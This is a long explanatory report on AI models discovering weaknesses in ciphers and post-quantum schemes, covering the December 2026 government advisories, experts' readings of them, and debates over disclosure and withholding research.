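Many algorithms are already in use but have had little expert attention. The people in a position to act are the standards bodies that approved them and the companies that build them into products. An audit tells them how much of the security margin is left. Take LEA, the cipher for small devices. Anthropic's attack reaches 13 of its 24 rounds, which leaves

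(24 − 13) ÷ 24 ≈ 46%

of the rounds as a margin. The same sum for AES-128 gives 30%, since attacks reach seven of its ten rounds. By this measure LEA looks safer, but it's a poor way to compare the two, because the attack on LEA runs on a desktop computer and the one on AES will never run anywhere. LEA has also had far less study, so the next improvement may be easier to find.

If an audit finds a weakness, a standards body can add rounds for new products or withdraw the algorithm, and a manufacturer can choose another cipher for its next model. Neither can do much for a device already installed in a factory wall with the cipher built into its chip. Its owner may have to add another layer of encryption or replace the device. Publishing the audit would also help attackers, so the owners of old systems need warning first. In July, Anthropic described such audits as a chance to study the "long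 tail" of ciphers in use around the world.

### Green's argument about timing

Matthew Green wrote in July that there had never been a better time for AI's skill at cryptanalysis to emerge publicly. Governments and companies are replacing RSA and elliptic curves with post-quantum algorithms, and several standards are not yet final. A weakness found now can keep an algorithm out of the new systems. If AI models search hard and find nothing, people will have better reasons to trust the algorithms they adopt.

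Green adds the condition that AI must not undermine all of the hard problems at once. Public-key cryptography relies on only a handful of them. He mentions that we may live in "Minicrypt", one of five hypothetical worlds that the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described in 1995. In Minicrypt, some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, so symmetric ciphers and hash functions can be secure. Signatures can be too, because SLH-DSA needs only a good hash function. But public-key encryption is impossible, and two strangers can't agree on a secret key over an open network. They would have to exchange keys in advance, perhaps by courier. No published attack suggests that we live in Minicrypt, but nobody has proved that we don't.

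Green's argument is strongest for algorithms like HAWK that are still candidates. It is weaker for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which had been standards for almost two years when Green wrote and were already being installed by companies. A serious flaw in either would require a second migration. Green was also writing four months before the government announced discoveries that affect algorithms already in use. The replacements may have arrived in time to be tested, but many organisations have not yet installed them.

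### Attackers can search too

Anyone who can pay for a capable model can look for the same weaknesses, as the second attack on HAWK, made with GPT-5.6, shows. This matters less before an algorithm is adopted than after. An attacker who finds a flaw in a candidate gains nothing unless the candidate becomes a standard, so the best plan is to keep quiet and wait. That plan fails if a single honest researcher finds and publishes the flaw, which becomes more likely as more people have good models. After adoption, the attacker has the advantage because they can use the flaw at once, while defenders need years to replace the algorithm.

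Saarinen adds that AI "can't find bugs that aren't there", so searching a sound algorithm does its users no harm. He worries more about who is allowed to search. In August he called for powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography, and compared the politics of closed American models with the US government's attempts to control the spread of cryptography in the 1990s. His worry looks better founded now. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA has shut down cryptography research with AI at the leading companies. The agency has also proposed that any future work require security clearances and give it a "first look" at the findings. Soghoian thinks stopping the research is unwise and won't work. Such rules might delay the release of a dangerous attack, but they would not bind attackers in other countries, and they would keep the strongest models away from the people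 who design and review new standards.

### What a fruitless search proves

A search that finds nothing is only as reassuring as the search was good. Here is an example with invented numbers. A reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that an algorithm has a serious weakness, and runs a search that would find such a weakness half the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists falls to

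(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

With a search that would succeed only one time in ten, the chance falls to just 18%, and the reviewer has learned almost nothing.

Nobody knows how likely today's models are to find a new weakness. Their scores on algorithms with known attacks don't reliably show this, because the models may have remembered some of those attacks. Later models also find attacks that earlier ones missed, as MiniMax's did only months after the first CryptanalysisBench tests.

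A standards body would therefore have to repeat its searches whenever a much better model appears. At $100,000 each, the price of the HAWK search, testing all eight remaining signature candidates four times a year would cost

8 × 4 × $100,000 = $3.2 million

a year, before paying any experts to check the results. That is a small sum beside the cost of replacing a standard across the internet. It would still not show that the survivors are secure, and a body that reported only "AI found nothing" would be giving people false comfort. It would need to report the model, the effort and how the same set-up performed on algorithms with known flaws.

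### Larger margins

Designers can also assume that attacks will improve and build in a safety margin. In symmetric cryptography, this adds little overhead. Keccak's six extra rounds, for example, increased the computation by a third without changing the size of the output. For public-key algorithms, CIRG recommends that users of the current NIST standards choose the highest security level each application can support. Higher levels require larger keys and messages. A public key takes 800 bytes in the smallest version of ML-KEM and 1,568 in the largest.

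Using a larger version of an algorithm protects against attacks that make the underlying problem somewhat easier to solve. Even after Anthropic's attack, the estimated strength of HAWK-1024 was higher than people had originally expected from HAWK-512, though using it meant doubling the key size. A larger version offers almost no protection against an attack like the one that broke even SIKE's largest version in under a day.

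### Less structure

Structure that makes an algorithm more efficient also gives attackers something to exploit. Rainbow, a signature scheme that reached the final round of NIST's first post-quantum competition, added a layer of structure to the UOV scheme to make it more efficient. In 2022 Ward Beullens used that structure to recover a key for Rainbow's smallest version in a weekend on a laptop. UOV, which lacks the extra layer, is still a candidate for standardization.

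Designers of lattice schemes can also choose whether to use structure that an attacker might exploit. Anthropic's November algorithm exploits the regular blocks in ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but it is far too slow to threaten them. CIRG counts the company's failure to find a better attack on unstructured lattices as part of the meaningful evidence that those are secure. Wang Xiaoyun, a cryptographer at Tsinghua University, has said that Chinese researchers are concentrating on lattice algorithms without this structure because they consider such algorithms stronger. But FrodoKEM, a key-exchange scheme built on unstructured lattices, has public keys of at least 9,616 bytes, 12 times the size of the smallest ML-KEM key.

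### More than one hard problem

If standards rely on several different mathematical problems, one discovery is less likely to defeat them all. NIST has chosen HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a second key-exchange standard after ML-KEM. When it announced the choice, NIST expected to publish the final version in about two years. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added Classic McEliece, which also relies on codes, to one of its standards in 2026. CIRG "strongly" recommends that NIST and other bodies give priority to more public-key systems based on diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. It also encourages hybrids that combine schemes with different foundations.

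Adding standards based on different mathematical problems can have serious drawbacks. The smallest public key for Classic McEliece is about 261,000 bytes, more than 300 times the size of ML-KEM's smallest. Each additional standard also needs code, testing and experts who understand it, and few people have that expertise. Different problems can also share a weakness. RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography seemed to rely on independent problems until Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer solve both.

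Hash-based signatures offer another trade-off. SLH-DSA avoids structured problems entirely, but its signatures take at least 7,856 bytes, compared with 2,420 for the smallest version of ML-DSA. In April 2026, NIST's *Call for comments: ipd SP 800-230* (2026) proposed six variants with smaller signatures for signing software and digital certificates, but each key may sign at most 2^24 times, or about 16.8 million. A company that signs ten software updates a day would never reach that limit, while a web server that signed once a second would reach it in 194 days.

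### What a proof leaves open

The security proof of a public-key scheme is usually a reduction, which converts any attack on the scheme into a solution to a hard problem. If solving the problem takes at least 2^150 operations and the conversion adds a factor of 2^10 to the work, then breaking the scheme takes at least

2^150 ÷ 2^10 = 2^140

operations. Now imagine that someone finds a way to solve the problem in 2^108. Every line of the proof is still correct, but it now guarantees only 2^98. The proof says nothing about how hard the problem is. Designers estimate that from the best known attack and choose the sizes of their keys accordingly.

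HAWK's history shows how this can go wrong gradually. Saarinen observes that its proofs became more rigorous over the years while the assumptions they relied on became "less clean". Each HAWK signature reveals a short vector in the lattice, and the original proof assumed that an attacker who had seen many of these could not produce another. But a known symmetry of the lattice easily turns one short vector into another. After researchers pointed this out, the designers amended the assumption to exclude vectors obtained from more of these public symmetries. This fixed the proof, but it then relied on a problem specific to HAWK, which few people outside the field had any reason to study.

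A security proof that makes fewer assumptions is less likely to be undermined by new results. In 2026 researchers described a way to tell a McEliece public key from random data. This would be alarming if the scheme's security depended on the two being indistinguishable, but Saarinen points out that the proofs for Classic McEliece do not assume this. The same researchers suggest that their method might also be used to decrypt messages, but they have not tested it from start to finish, and Saarinen has seen no convincing evidence either way.

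Proofs can also be wrong, as KINDI's was, and nobody may notice. Saarinen describes 80-page papers with 50 pages of proofs that reviewers did not have to read. He predicts that conferences that already ask for working code will start asking for machine-checkable proofs when a proof is a main contribution. This would catch gaps in the argument and several of the failures that Naskrecki's agents found in published constructions, but it would not have caught the weakness in HAWK.

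### Flaws in cryptographic libraries

Models find mistakes in code more often than in mathematics. Ten of the 14 full-strength breaks in CryptanalysisBench came from bugs in sample code. Well-maintained software should have fewer bugs, but Anthropic has not said how many flaws Mythos Preview found in major cryptographic libraries.

Neither kind of review can replace the other. An attacker could still recover the key from a flawless implementation of SIKE in an hour, and studying the mathematics of AES will not reveal that a program reads past the end of its memory. Defenders may need code review more urgently during the move to post-quantum algorithms, because they are replacing programs that people have attacked and repaired for decades with ones only a few years old.

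## The undisclosed weaknesses announced in December 2026

On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced weaknesses that AI models had found in cryptography already in use. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so an update can't repair them as it could a faulty cryptographic library. Neither the agencies nor the companies involved have named the algorithms. Outsiders have only a few short statements to work from, and some of what people now repeat as fact is inference from those statements.

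### The announcements

On Wednesday 2 December, the NSA told everyone who owns, runs or supplies US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems carry the government's classified and military information. The NSA repeated its concern about quantum computers and said that "frontier SI companies" had told the government about discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems in use. SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. In accompanying guidance, the agency told operators to record which algorithms each system uses and to look especially for any the NSA has not approved.

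The same day, the NSA issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. They linked the discoveries to AI models' recent success with unsolved mathematical problems. They said that, after consulting the companies, they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography. They also said the administration had further accelerated the upgrade President Trump ordered in June. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that eight technology companies endorsed the guidance late that night: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle.

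Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded on 2 December by urging organisations to act on its existing timetable. The next day, its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed to journalists that there was a new and valid discovery about algorithms in use but would not name them, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

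In its own statement late on 3 December, NIST told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned transition, starting with high-risk and critical systems. Soghoian reports that NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older standards.

On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had made the discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the Financial Times had already named the two companies.

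The next day, Reuters reported on the NSA's proposed restrictions on AI cryptography research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) attributes the report to two people familiar with the matter. According to Alspach's summary of the reports, Google largely halted its cryptography research in November, Anthropic had been in a "holding pattern" since October, and OpenAI had paused some work at the NSA's request. Geller's *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (2026) reports that by 7 December, companies and independent experts were arguing that such controls would harm national security.

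### What the agencies and companies have confirmed

Anthropic and OpenAI gave the fullest account of the weaknesses. Their researchers, working separately, found them "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses "have always existed" in the underlying mathematics, do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and are unrelated to Anthropic's November lattice papers.

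No outside researcher has publicly checked any of this. Whitehouse called the discovery "valid", but the NCSC had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, so his confirmation may not be independent. There is still little reason to doubt that the weaknesses are real, because two competing companies and two governments agree on the main points. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know what the weaknesses are, are also bringing forward the expensive replacement of their own older cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

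There is less evidence behind the reassurance about post-quantum standards than the number of statements suggests. Soghoian thinks NIST's expression of confidence refers to the published lattice papers. If so, NIST has given no public opinion on the private discoveries, and the remaining evidence is the companies' assurances and the NSA's behaviour. The NSA is telling operators of the most sensitive US networks to move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which would be reckless if it knew of a serious weakness in either.

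Everyone has also said that there is no immediate threat, but in slightly different words.

| Who | What they said there was not | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| US agencies, 2 December | An "immediate and widespread threat" to the affected cryptography | An immediate threat to a few targets, or a widespread one later |
| Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC, 3 December | An "immediate threat" | A later threat |
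| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | An "immediate threat to the public" | An immediate threat to governments, or a later one to everyone |

The last column lists threats that are consistent with the wording, but nobody has confirmed any of them. Valsorda suggests that the American wording may describe a barely practical attack, which takes time and which few organisations can afford to run. This would fit with Whitehouse's comment that he did not expect criminals to exploit the discovery and that it would remain "the domain of national security". But Valsorda's reading relies on two adjectives in a press release, and officials do not always choose their words that carefully.

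### What outsiders have inferred

Valsorda maintains the Go programming language's cryptographic library. He published his analysis within hours of the NSA's advisory and apologised for drafting it hastily. His main conclusion is that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He based this on the NSA's examples of algorithms to look for.

The examples include elliptic curves "other than P-384 or P-521", which are two of the larger curves. The phrase covers P-256, a 256-bit curve used across much of the internet, without naming it. The NSA also listed pairing-based cryptography, a specialised family of methods that mostly uses curves of about that size, and the signature method EdDSA, which Valsorda takes to mean its 256-bit version. RSA was not among the examples, and the NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap for certificates on systems that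 cannot yet move to post-quantum signatures.

Valsorda found another clue in the advice on key exchange. The NSA had previously recommended against hybrids, but it now accepts a widely available one that combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve. He concludes that the NSA is in such a hurry that it will take whatever people can install soonest. (Using the curve this way does no harm even if it is weak, since the connection stays secure as long as ML-KEM does.)

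Matishak and Martin give good reasons for caution. The NSA did not say that anyone had broken or weakened the algorithms on its list, and it had never approved any of them for national security systems. An official who only wanted to find unapproved algorithms could have written much the same list without any new discovery, so the list by itself is weak evidence of one. The change of policy on hybrids is harder to explain as routine, but it is better evidence of how urgent the NSA considers the move than of which algorithm prompted it.

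Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers. He reasons that a new quantum algorithm would be a significant threat only if someone had also made great progress in building quantum computers, and the NSA mentioned no such progress. His inference is plausible, but officials have not confirmed it. Whitehouse declined to say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

Other experts largely agree with Valsorda, but they are mostly reading the same document. Bellovin's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* also concludes that some curves are weaker than previously thought. It adds that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests AI has made no progress on factoring. But Bellovin describes the exercise as reading tea leaves and relies on Valsorda's analysis, so his agreement adds little new evidence.

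Working from the same list, Schneier wrote on 3 December that it implied a break in elliptic-curve systems, though "almost certainly" not one that exposes systems in operation. In a later update, he said a reliable source had told him that P-256 was broken. He repeated his reminder about what cryptographers mean by "broken", and said that he did not know the details and that other algorithms were safe for now.

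The tip might be better evidence, because a source could have direct knowledge of the discovery. But Schneier did not name the person or say how they knew. Valsorda's analysis had been public since the previous day, and Schneier quoted it in the same post, so the source may have been repeating a conclusion that was already circulating. Schneier noted that the tip matched cryptographers' "collective hunches", which could mean either that the hunches were right or that the tip was one of them.

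Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said he had inside information. He posted that Cloudflare had been "briefed on something", that it was a big deal and that he could not yet give all the details. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. His advice is stricter than that of Valsorda, who thinks RSA might be fine as an interim measure, and of the NSA, which is willing to accept larger RSA keys for now.

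Prince later told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack, 2026) describes this as walking back his first statement. His original advice is weak evidence that anyone has found a new attack on RSA, because the quantum threat could have led a cautious executive to recommend replacing both RSA and elliptic curves, whatever the briefing contained.

Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thinks people are reading too much into the advisories. In a LinkedIn post that Soghoian summarises, Joyce calls the transition a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency. His experience at the agency makes his view a useful check on analyses that find meaning in every listed item. But he and Valsorda could both be right about the facts, since some curves could be weaker than people believed and still not need replacing this week. They disagree more about how much the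 wording reveals and how quickly organisations should act.

Soghoian understands that the people who could settle these questions have agreed to keep the details secret, and that anyone who spoke out could be excluded from the most important event in their field during their careers. Academic cryptographers have said little about the private findings. A wrong inference could therefore circulate for weeks before someone who knows the details corrects it.

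### What is still secret

The agencies and companies have not published the names of the affected algorithms, the methods the models used or the exact dates of the discoveries. They have not said whether an attack needs a quantum computer. It is also unclear how many weaknesses there are, since the US agencies wrote of "discoveries" while Whitehouse spoke of "a discovery". The companies worked separately and have not said whether they found the same thing.

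For most users, the most important missing detail is how much computation an attack would take. Cryptographers would call a 128-bit algorithm broken whether the best attack needed 2^100 operations or 2^60. Aumasson's imaginary machine would take about 400 years to carry out the first attack, which would be a reason to plan a replacement. It would finish the second in about a hundredth of a second, which would be a disaster. These figures are only illustrative, and the public statements include no actual ones. Even if a particular algorithm were confirmed to be "broken", its users would not know how worried to be without that information.

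Nobody has said publicly whether anyone knew about the weaknesses before the AI companies did. Soghoian raises this question about the NSA, which says it employs more mathematicians than any other US organisation. If the weaknesses have always existed, a government could have found them years ago and kept quiet. There is no public evidence that one did, but the danger may have begun before the models found them.

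### How "no immediate threat" and "move now" can both be right

On the same day that it helped reassure the public, the NSA told organisations to hurry. The two messages are consistent, although some readers found them contradictory. Whether there is an immediate threat depends on what attackers can do today, but how soon to replace an algorithm depends on what they will be able to do by the time the replacement is finished, and on how long the data must stay secret.

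Attacks tend to need less computation once researchers know where to look. Progress can be very fast: the computation needed for the best attack on six-round AES fell by a factor of about 268 million in two years. It can also stall for a long time, as it did for seven rounds. Nobody can tell in advance how quickly attacks on a new weakness will improve. Officials may be right that an attack is impractical in December without knowing whether it will still be impractical in two years.

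Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve. They have more reason than usual to expect this because the models that find the attacks are also improving. Alspach cites an Axios report that Anthropic and OpenAI, and to a lesser extent Google, told officials they were making progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption far faster than anyone had expected.

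Recorded data makes waiting riskier still. Suppose a company needs four years to replace its key exchange, and each message it sends has to stay secret for ten years. A message sent on the last day before the replacement must remain unreadable until

4 + 10 = 14 years from now.

Now suppose an attack becomes practical in year eight. The company has been using the new algorithm for four years, but an eavesdropper who recorded its earlier traffic can read all of it. Messages from the first day will be exposed two years too early, and messages from the last day before the change six years too early. If the company had finished in one year instead of four, the eavesdropper would have only one year of readable recordings, none exposed more than three years too early. The faster replacement would have protected three years of messages, even though no attack was practical while the work was going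 on.

The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any weakness that gets worse over time. It also shows why the right advice differs between organisations. An organisation whose messages lose their value after a month faces little risk from recordings of them. Bellovin warns that the NSA's "threat model is probably not your threat model".

Whitehouse similarly said that people "should not worry about their bank account security", and that those who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates will receive the new protection without doing anything. He estimated that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic. This supports the claim that the public faces no immediate danger, but signatures are harder to replace than encryption, and Valsorda says post-quantum signatures are nowhere near as widely available.

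The two governments still disagree somewhat about what to do. The US agencies want organisations to move faster than planned, while the NCSC has kept its timetable, under which the highest-priority systems move by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said the discovery should end any idea that those deadlines are optional. British officials may have judged their deadlines early enough already, or they may know less than the Americans do. An organisation that has to satisfy both would be sensible to follow the faster schedule for its most sensitive data.

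### Unclear messages and public reaction

Much of the confusion came from the timing. Anthropic had published its lattice papers two days before the NSA's warning, and the NSA did not say whether the two were connected. Matishak and Martin reported on 2 December that this was unclear. Whitehouse distinguished them the next day, saying that the new discovery was "not in the same ballpark". But hours later, NIST opened its statement by mentioning "recent reports from Anthropic and the NSA". The companies did not publicly rule out a connection until 5 December. For three days, a reader could easily have concluded that the warning was about weaknesses in post-quantum algorithms, and that the government was telling people to move to those same algorithms.

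The vocabulary added to the confusion. The NSA warned about discoveries by AI companies and about quantum computers in consecutive sentences, and the remedy it recommended has "quantum" in its name. Prince suggested that "post-AI" might be a better name for the new standards. Paoletto described the discoveries as adding to existing concerns about quantum computing, but the article's headline, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, mentioned only the quantum threat. The term "SI" was also unclear, and the first commenter on Schneier's post asked whether SI companies were ones that had adopted the metric system.

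Journalists also had to turn cautious official statements into news. Geller (2026) began *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* by reporting that, according to the government, AI models were getting closer to cracking the encryption behind all of modern life. The agencies had said only that discoveries affected "some cryptography". Geller also reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should move quickly anyway. Shostack called the coverage in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal "breathless". Although he is a security specialist, he also found the NSA's guidelines unclear.

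Some of the alarm was reasonable. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" and that he was fairly surprised to see it. Schneier thought the more panicked statements were unwarranted, but the problem seemed "real and important" to him because the NSA doesn't say such things lightly. Soghoian finds it striking that the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust, has been the most useful source of technical information, while NIST named no algorithms and did not link to its statement from its home page.

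Cryptocurrency owners had reason to worry, because Bitcoin users authorise payments with elliptic-curve signatures. The Wall Street Journal wrote of fears of a "Bitcoin Doomsday". On 3 December, hours after the US warning, four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year each moved 50 bitcoins to newer and more secure types of address. Tsai quotes a CoinDesk report that linked the transfers to renewed fears about quantum computers. The owner or owners may well have been reacting to the news, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

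Soghoian is more concerned about what frightened organisations will do to their own systems. Fixing computers before the year 2000 took years of planning and testing, and Soghoian fears a similar upgrade without that preparation. Hurried changes can take important systems offline, and Soghoian cites the recent outage at the US Federal Aviation Administration as an example of the havoc network changes can cause. The agencies could have reduced this risk by saying on 2 December that the discoveries were separate from the lattice papers, as the companies did three days later. Saying so would not have revealed anything about an attack.

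## How AI companies describe and release their findings

When Anthropic published its attacks on HAWK and AES in July, it included how much the work cost, code that runs the HAWK attack and even the researcher's typing errors. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed much more serious findings in five paragraphs, without naming an algorithm. Some of that difference is sensible, since an attack on HAWK couldn't harm anyone. But it means that outsiders have to trust the companies about the most important findings, because they can check only the harmless ones.

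### Three releases compared

| | July: HAWK and AES | November: lattice papers | December: joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | HAWK and seven-round AES | Lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Not given |
| Method | Two papers | Four papers | Not given |
| Code and transcript | Code, and the model's reasoning from one AES session | Proofs in Lean; no transcript with the announcement | Neither |
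| Cost and human input | About $100,000 per attack; the wording of the main AES prompts | Neither in the announcement | Neither |
| Outside review | Academics, whom Anthropic did not name | Cryptographers who published their own assessment | None in public |
| First to know | HAWK's designers, in June | Outside cryptographers, on 16 November, and the US government | The US government, on a date the companies withhold |
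| Public announcement | 28 July | 30 November | 2 December by US agencies, 5 December by the companies |

In July Anthropic described the model's independence in three ways. It said the model produced the two results "mostly autonomously". In one place it said the model found the AES attack "fully autonomously", and in another "almost entirely autonomously". Anthropic also published the prompts, so readers could judge for themselves.

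Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that their "researchers" found the weaknesses reported in December while testing unreleased models, which leaves unclear how much of the work the models did. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies had confirmed that their models found the flaws. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) also credited AI with the discovery. That is the natural reading of the companies' statements, but they have not said what people contributed.

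Even the July release did not include the model, as Green (2026) pointed out in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*. Anyone could run the attack on HAWK's smallest version, but only Anthropic could confirm that finding it took 60 hours and $100,000.

### Coordinated disclosure in the July case

Coordinated disclosure means telling the people who can fix a weakness before telling the public. The finder of a software bug reports it privately to the maker, who prepares an update, and the two publish at about the same time. Finders often set a deadline so that the maker can't ignore the report. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such bugs, normally allows 90 days.

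Anthropic followed much the same steps for HAWK. It sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and asked academics to confirm its findings. It also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners and discussed the implications with them. The news reached NIST's public mailing list on 28 July, when Anthropic published the papers.

The designers therefore had between four and eight weeks' notice, depending on the day in June they were notified. That was long enough to consider repairs before they withdrew HAWK. Waiting much longer would have achieved little, because Luo's anonymous preprint of 17 July had already revealed a weakness in the scheme.

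The weakness in HAWK was easy to disclose because HAWK had a known team of designers who could withdraw the scheme, and a leak would not have exposed any users. The AES attack was even easier to disclose because nobody uses the seven-round version and there was nothing to fix.

### Why deployed mathematics has no owner to notify

Nobody can withdraw RSA or the standard elliptic curves the way HAWK's team withdrew HAWK, because their inventors don't control the products that use them. NIST can change a US standard, but that doesn't change the software already running in a bank or a phone. Library maintainers, browser makers, equipment manufacturers and foreign governments would each have to make their own changes.

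Telling all of them in private would probably fail. If each organisation had a 1% chance of leaking the secret, the chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

with 20 organisations, and about 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the leaked title of the main November paper showed how quickly a small slip can spread. In the timeline that Mowshowitz (2026) gives in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the title was out by 7:10 on the morning after Hoskinson posted its fingerprint, almost 11 hours before Anthropic's announcement.

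On the other hand, most of these organisations don't need to see the attack. HAWK's designers had to study it to learn whether they could repair their scheme, but a bank replacing an older key exchange with ML-KEM does the same work whatever the reason. US agencies could therefore publish the remedy on 2 December and keep the weakness secret. But a bank that doesn't know which algorithm is weak, or how practical the attack is, will struggle to decide which systems to replace first.

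### What the companies' wording means

In July Anthropic wrote that its results "do not currently affect any production systems". This was well supported, because HAWK was only a candidate standard and the AES attack was on a version with fewer rounds than the real cipher, which has at least ten. Anthropic also called these two attacks the strongest it had found to date, so as far as anyone can tell it was not withholding a worse result. The word "currently" allowed for later improvements to the attacks. Some of the coverage got this right, including an article titled *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*.

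In its November announcement, most of which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic similarly claimed that the lattice results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. It said its method was "dramatically slower" than existing attacks at the key sizes people use. It also said it had tested whether the method could be extended to threaten widely deployed systems, and that "it could not".

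Those last three words are too strong. Anthropic's failed attempt doesn't show that every attempt will fail. CIRG expected improvements soon, and Ryan's answer to whether the result breaks the standards was "Not yet". Anthropic was more cautious elsewhere in its announcement, where it said the papers had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

Betz (2026), in *Anthropic AI tests future encryption limits*, told Fox Business readers that the models had found "a theoretical shortcut in post-quantum encryption standards". Readers could easily miss the importance of "theoretical", because at real key sizes the shortcut takes much longer than the usual attack. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, tried to calm readers of the scarier headlines but wrongly wrote that the result concerned a new generation of puzzles and "not the current puzzles". The result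 is reassuring because the attack is far too slow, not because ML-KEM is yet to be adopted. Ryan notes that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already use it.

In December, the companies wrote that the weaknesses "have always existed". This is true of any mathematical weakness. SIKE, for example, was as breakable when its designers published it as when Castryck and Decru broke it. The phrase is useful for readers who know little about cryptography, because it makes clear that the models did not create the problem. But the risk still rises when somebody finds a weakness, because nobody can use an attack that nobody knows.

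The phrase also doesn't tell readers whether someone else found the weaknesses earlier. Constantin's article uses "have always existed" in its headline and later quotes Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC as saying that the "discovery is new". Both can be true, because an old weakness can be newly discovered. Whitehouse may also have meant only that the discovery was new to the people who briefed him.

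Because these statements are so short, small differences in wording matter. The companies said they had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". Ma's opening sentence omits "some" and refers to weaknesses in "the cryptography used across the internet", but Ma includes the word in the next paragraph.

Employees were not always as careful as their companies were in official statements. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* describes vague social media posts by employees in the weeks before the lattice papers, along with claims by researchers that they had seen the findings. Readers could not tell from these hints whether the findings amounted to a harmless theorem or a disastrous weakness.

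Silence then made false claims hard to deal with. On 4 December, Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, posted that there was a proof of P = BQP. This would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, including factoring. Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied it. The denial was useful, but if a company denies false rumours one by one, people will start to suspect that the ones it doesn't deny are true.

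### Commercial interest and the evidence

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, so a report that a model has outdone the experts also advertises the product. In July Anthropic wrote that Claude could do cryptographic research "at the level of top experts". That is a generous conclusion to draw from two successes that the company chose to publish. Green thought one of them was much less interesting than it sounded. Even a warning can help a company's reputation, because customers and investors learn from it how capable the unreleased models are.

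The November dates are poor evidence of any motive, though they also invite suspicion. Anthropic sent its lattice drafts to outside cryptographers on 16 November, first sold shares to the public on 19 November and published the papers on 30 November. A critic could say that it held back awkward news until after the sale. But a company that wanted to use the papers to excite investors would have published them before the sale, and two weeks is a short time for outside review.

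Readers can learn more from what each release lets other people check than from the company's motives. In July, people could check whether Anthropic's program produced a working HAWK key. Anthropic also published unflattering details, such as the model's early insistence that the AES task was impossible. In November, outside cryptographers could read the papers and estimate for themselves the resources the attack required.

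Outsiders cannot test anything in the December statement. Its main support is still that two rival companies and two governments agree on it. The companies' commercial interest is therefore a good reason to doubt how impressive the undisclosed findings are, but a weak reason to doubt that they exist.

### The dispute over withholding

In July, Anthropic asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with immediate real-world impact. It said the answer would need input from academia, government and industry, and it planned a workshop for academics. By December, the companies knew of weaknesses in deployed cryptography, though none with an immediate impact on the public. They said they had consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when" but did not mention academics.

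The companies said they test models for this ability to learn what the models can do before release, and because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are also withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They have a fairly clear reason to withhold the methods, since an attacker could use them long before most organisations have replaced the affected algorithms. Their reason for withholding the dates is less obvious, and without the dates nobody can check their claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

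Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the 2012 Turing Award, supports responsible disclosure when people need time to assess and respond to a threat to deployed systems, but she opposes slowing the research itself (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that confidence in cryptography comes from decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories.

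Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data, so she has a commercial reason to want public confidence in cryptography. Her argument doesn't depend on that interest, and people who don't share it agree with her. The cryptographer Matt Blaze wrote, "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers," and defended Anthropic's attempts to make disruptive discoveries, even though he is a harsh critic of the AI industry (Blaze, 2026).

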